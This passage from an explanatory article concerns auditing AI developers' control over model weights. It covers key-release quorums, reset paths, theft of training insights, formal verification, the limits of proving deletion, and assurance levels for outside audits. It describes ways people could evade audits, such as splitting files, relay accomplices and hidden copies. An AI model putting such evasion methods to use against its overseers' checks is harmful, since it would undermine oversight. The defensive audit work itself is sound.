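| Recovery keys | A backup key for use after a power failure | Ask staff to recover a dummy file without the main key, and note what they use |
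| Editable approver lists | An administrator who can replace key holders | Try to add a test account as an approver |
| Old software still accepted | A flawed loader whose hash is still approved | Start each retired version and confirm that it receives no key |
| Exempted environments | Anthropic's feedback platforms, which ran without the biological filters | Send the same harmless test request through every route |
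| Rule changes | A committee that can amend its own ceremony rules | Find out who can change each rule, and how soon the change takes effect |
| Rebuilding the model | A rival that learns the training methods | Find the smallest group that knows enough to train it again |

An auditor can start an old loader and get a clear result for that version within minutes. A storage search is less conclusive because it covers only the disks the auditor knows about, and a thief could evade it by splitting a large file into small ones.

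A developer may keep some of these paths, such as a way to recover a lost key. If so, it should include them in its public description and, when it claims a quorum, count the people who can use them.

### Rebuilding the model from stolen research

Even after a developer destroys every copy of a model's weights, the knowledge of how to make them can remain. RAND's July 2026 report calls this knowledge "algorithmic insights", which include the design of the network, methods of choosing training data, and ways to improve a model after its main training run.

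The report lists 44 ways to steal insights, including all 38 from its earlier list for weights. Five of the six additions involve watching people or learning from them, for example by reading a screen over someone's shoulder, hiring a former employee, or getting a researcher to talk at a conference dinner. Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to explain in a conversation, so an egress limit does not protect them.

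A thief who has the insights but not the weights still needs computing power, data and skilled engineers. But RAND notes that a stolen method can improve every later model the thief trains, which makes some insights more valuable than any single set of weights.

Rebuilding a model also gets cheaper over time, even without theft. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that continued and computing prices stayed the same, matching a model that costs $100 million in computing today would cost $12.5 million in two years. This trend is an average over many models and may not hold for a particular one. Still, anyone who claims to have put a capability out of reach should specify who cannot reach it and for how long.

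The usual defence is compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the knowledge they need. An auditor can test it with the same search as before, by listing the parts of the training method, recording who knows or can open each one, and finding the smallest group that together has them all. If the head of research has every part, the effective quorum for rebuilding the model is one, even if the knowledge is carefully divided among everyone else.

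The search has to include former employees, who still remember what they worked on.

At RAND's highest security level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This would be difficult for an AI company, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The 20 experts RAND consulted strongly agreed that insights should be compartmentalized, but they disagreed about whether the strictest measures would be worth the damage to productivity and collaboration.

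### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. For a state machine, a program called a model checker can check every state the listed moves can produce and report any that are forbidden. In the example, each of the five holder positions has either its original holder or a replacement. The checkpoint either exists or doesn't, and the key service runs either its proper software or an altered version. That gives at most 2<sup>5</sup> × 2 × 2 = 128 states, which a computer can check almost instantly.

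If the checker finds no forbidden state, no sequence of the listed moves can lead to one. This is much stronger evidence than a drill provides, since a drill tests one sequence at a time. The checker is also good at finding combinations that people overlook, such as a harmless maintenance step that becomes dangerous after an emergency has changed someone's permissions.

However, the proof applies only to the system as the auditor drew it. If the auditor had left out the backup server, the checker could have confirmed that every release needs three people even though four administrators could each copy the checkpoint alone. A useful verification report therefore lists the moves and assumptions used in the proof, so that others can look for missing ones.

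The real software also has to behave as shown in the drawing. Engineers can prove this for a small program, such as the part of the key service that counts approvals, but the proof takes a lot of effort and gets much harder as programs grow. RAND includes formally verified systems software only at its highest level of protection for insights. Even then, the proof depends on assuming that the hardware works properly and that three apparently separate holders are three different people.

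### Why nobody can prove that a copy does not exist

A developer trying to prove that it has deleted a model can show an auditor empty disks, signed logs and a film of staff shredding hardware. It could show the same evidence after hiding a copy on another disk. A pocket-sized drive can hold 2 terabytes, which is enough for a trillion-weight model.

*Proving Erasure* (2019) defines what a proof of deletion would have to do. The owner of some data orders a storage company to delete it, and the company returns a certificate that is valid only if the data are gone. Owners could also use such certificates to recall encrypted files and re-encrypt them with a better method, knowing that no copy under the old encryption remained. An AI developer could do this with stored weights if researchers found a weakness in their encryption.

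Ordinary data can't support such a certificate in general because, as *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) explains, nothing can prevent whoever holds the data from making more copies. A limited kind of proof is possible if the auditor knows how much the device can store. Suppose a server has exactly 4 terabytes of storage, 2 of which hold model weights. The auditor sends it 4 terabytes of random data and asks for all of it back. Random data can't be compressed, so the server can return everything only if it has overwritten the weights. But if it has another 2 terabytes that the auditor doesn't know about, it can pass the test and keep the weights.

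An auditor who knows a device's memory size can still be fooled if another machine answers for it. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) proves that, without some restriction on how close an attacker can be to the auditor, every protocol of this kind can fail. An accomplice can give the right answers while the device that should have erased its memory sends and receives nothing. An auditor testing a particular server should therefore stand next to it and disconnect it from everything else, though even a perfect test would cover only that server.

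Quantum data are different because an unknown quantum state is physically impossible to copy. A quantum storage service could use this property to prove that it had deleted a customer's data. The property doesn't help with existing models, whose weights are ordinary numbers that the developer's machines have already copied many times.

An auditor can still gather evidence that makes it less likely that a copy survives. NIST's draft includes a sample certificate on which staff record how they erased each device. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced the draft in September 2025. According to NIST, the final version expands the types of keys that organisations may destroy to erase encrypted data, and adds guidance on how to do so.

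People are another source of evidence, since somebody usually knows about a hidden copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected ways for employees to report wrongdoing, and rewards for revealing stolen assets or unaccounted-for computing power. Rewards could also cover undeclared copies of weights. An unclaimed reward is weak evidence that no such copies exist, because the people who know about a copy may be the ones who made it.

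The auditor's conclusion should be no broader than the evidence. For example, an auditor may be able to support the claim "We found no other copy on these systems between March and June", but not the claim that no other copy exists.

### What an outside auditor needs to see

To look for reset paths, an auditor needs the storage inventory, permission lists, key service rules, change logs, and emergency and recovery procedures. She also needs the list of exceptions, which Anthropic, for example, has not published. She should be able to interview the people who run these systems and choose the drills herself, since a company that picks its own tests can avoid those it might fail.

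An auditor doesn't need the weights, and an auditor who could decrypt them would be another person who might steal them. Companies can let auditors read sensitive records on company premises or on monitored laptops, and can divide the work so that no auditor sees the whole system. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar arrangements, which companies already use when they examine a rival before buying it.

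Their paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide. The third column of the table applies them to reset paths.

| Level | How the auditors work | What they might miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months, relying heavily on the company's statements | Differences between written rules and actual practice | $300,000–600,000 |
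| AAL-2 | Several months, relying mainly on direct evidence from selected systems | Copies on systems they did not select; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Continuous access for years, with the whole company in scope | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

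An AAL-2 audit should find the administrator who can replace key holders, because her power appears in the permission lists. It would find the old checkpoint only if the auditors happened to select the backup server. It would probably miss a copy that managers had deliberately hidden, because auditors at this level assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

AAL-3 relies partly on compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company has used with the work it has declared. This could expose a secret training run, but it is much less useful for finding spare copies, because copying a file takes hardly any computing power.

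In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the best level that existed and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if major investment began soon. The dates were very uncertain, and the costs were rough estimates.

Auditors also need to be free to report bad news. A company that pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, so at AAL-3 the funding has to come from another source. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. When searching for reset paths, the auditor could assume that a single person can get the weights through any system the company won't let them examine. California's law doesn't currently require an independent audit.

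### What the company can publish

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and give the public a summary or a redacted version. After an audit for reset paths, the company could safely publish the exact forbidden outcome, the audit's dates and assurance level, who paid for the audit, and how many routes the auditor found and closed. It should withhold the names of administrators, the locations of copies, and the details of any route that is still open.

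The effective quorum is harder to publish safely. If the company announces that it is one, criminals learn they need to bribe only one person, but if the company never announces it, the public may go on believing in a three-person rule that doesn't work. The auditor could give the company a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to make repairs, and then publish both the old and new figures. If the company missed the deadline, the auditor could say publicly that the official quorum is not reliable, without saying why.

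The company might also be tempted to soften the confidential report later. The auditor can make any change detectable by putting the report's hash in a transparency log on the day she signs it. A court or regulator that receives the report can then check that nobody has altered it.

Any published finding also needs expiry conditions. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. In the example, the finding that a release needs three people should lapse when the developer appoints another administrator, opens a data centre or changes the key service's software. The public page should then mark the finding as out of date until the auditor repeats the search.
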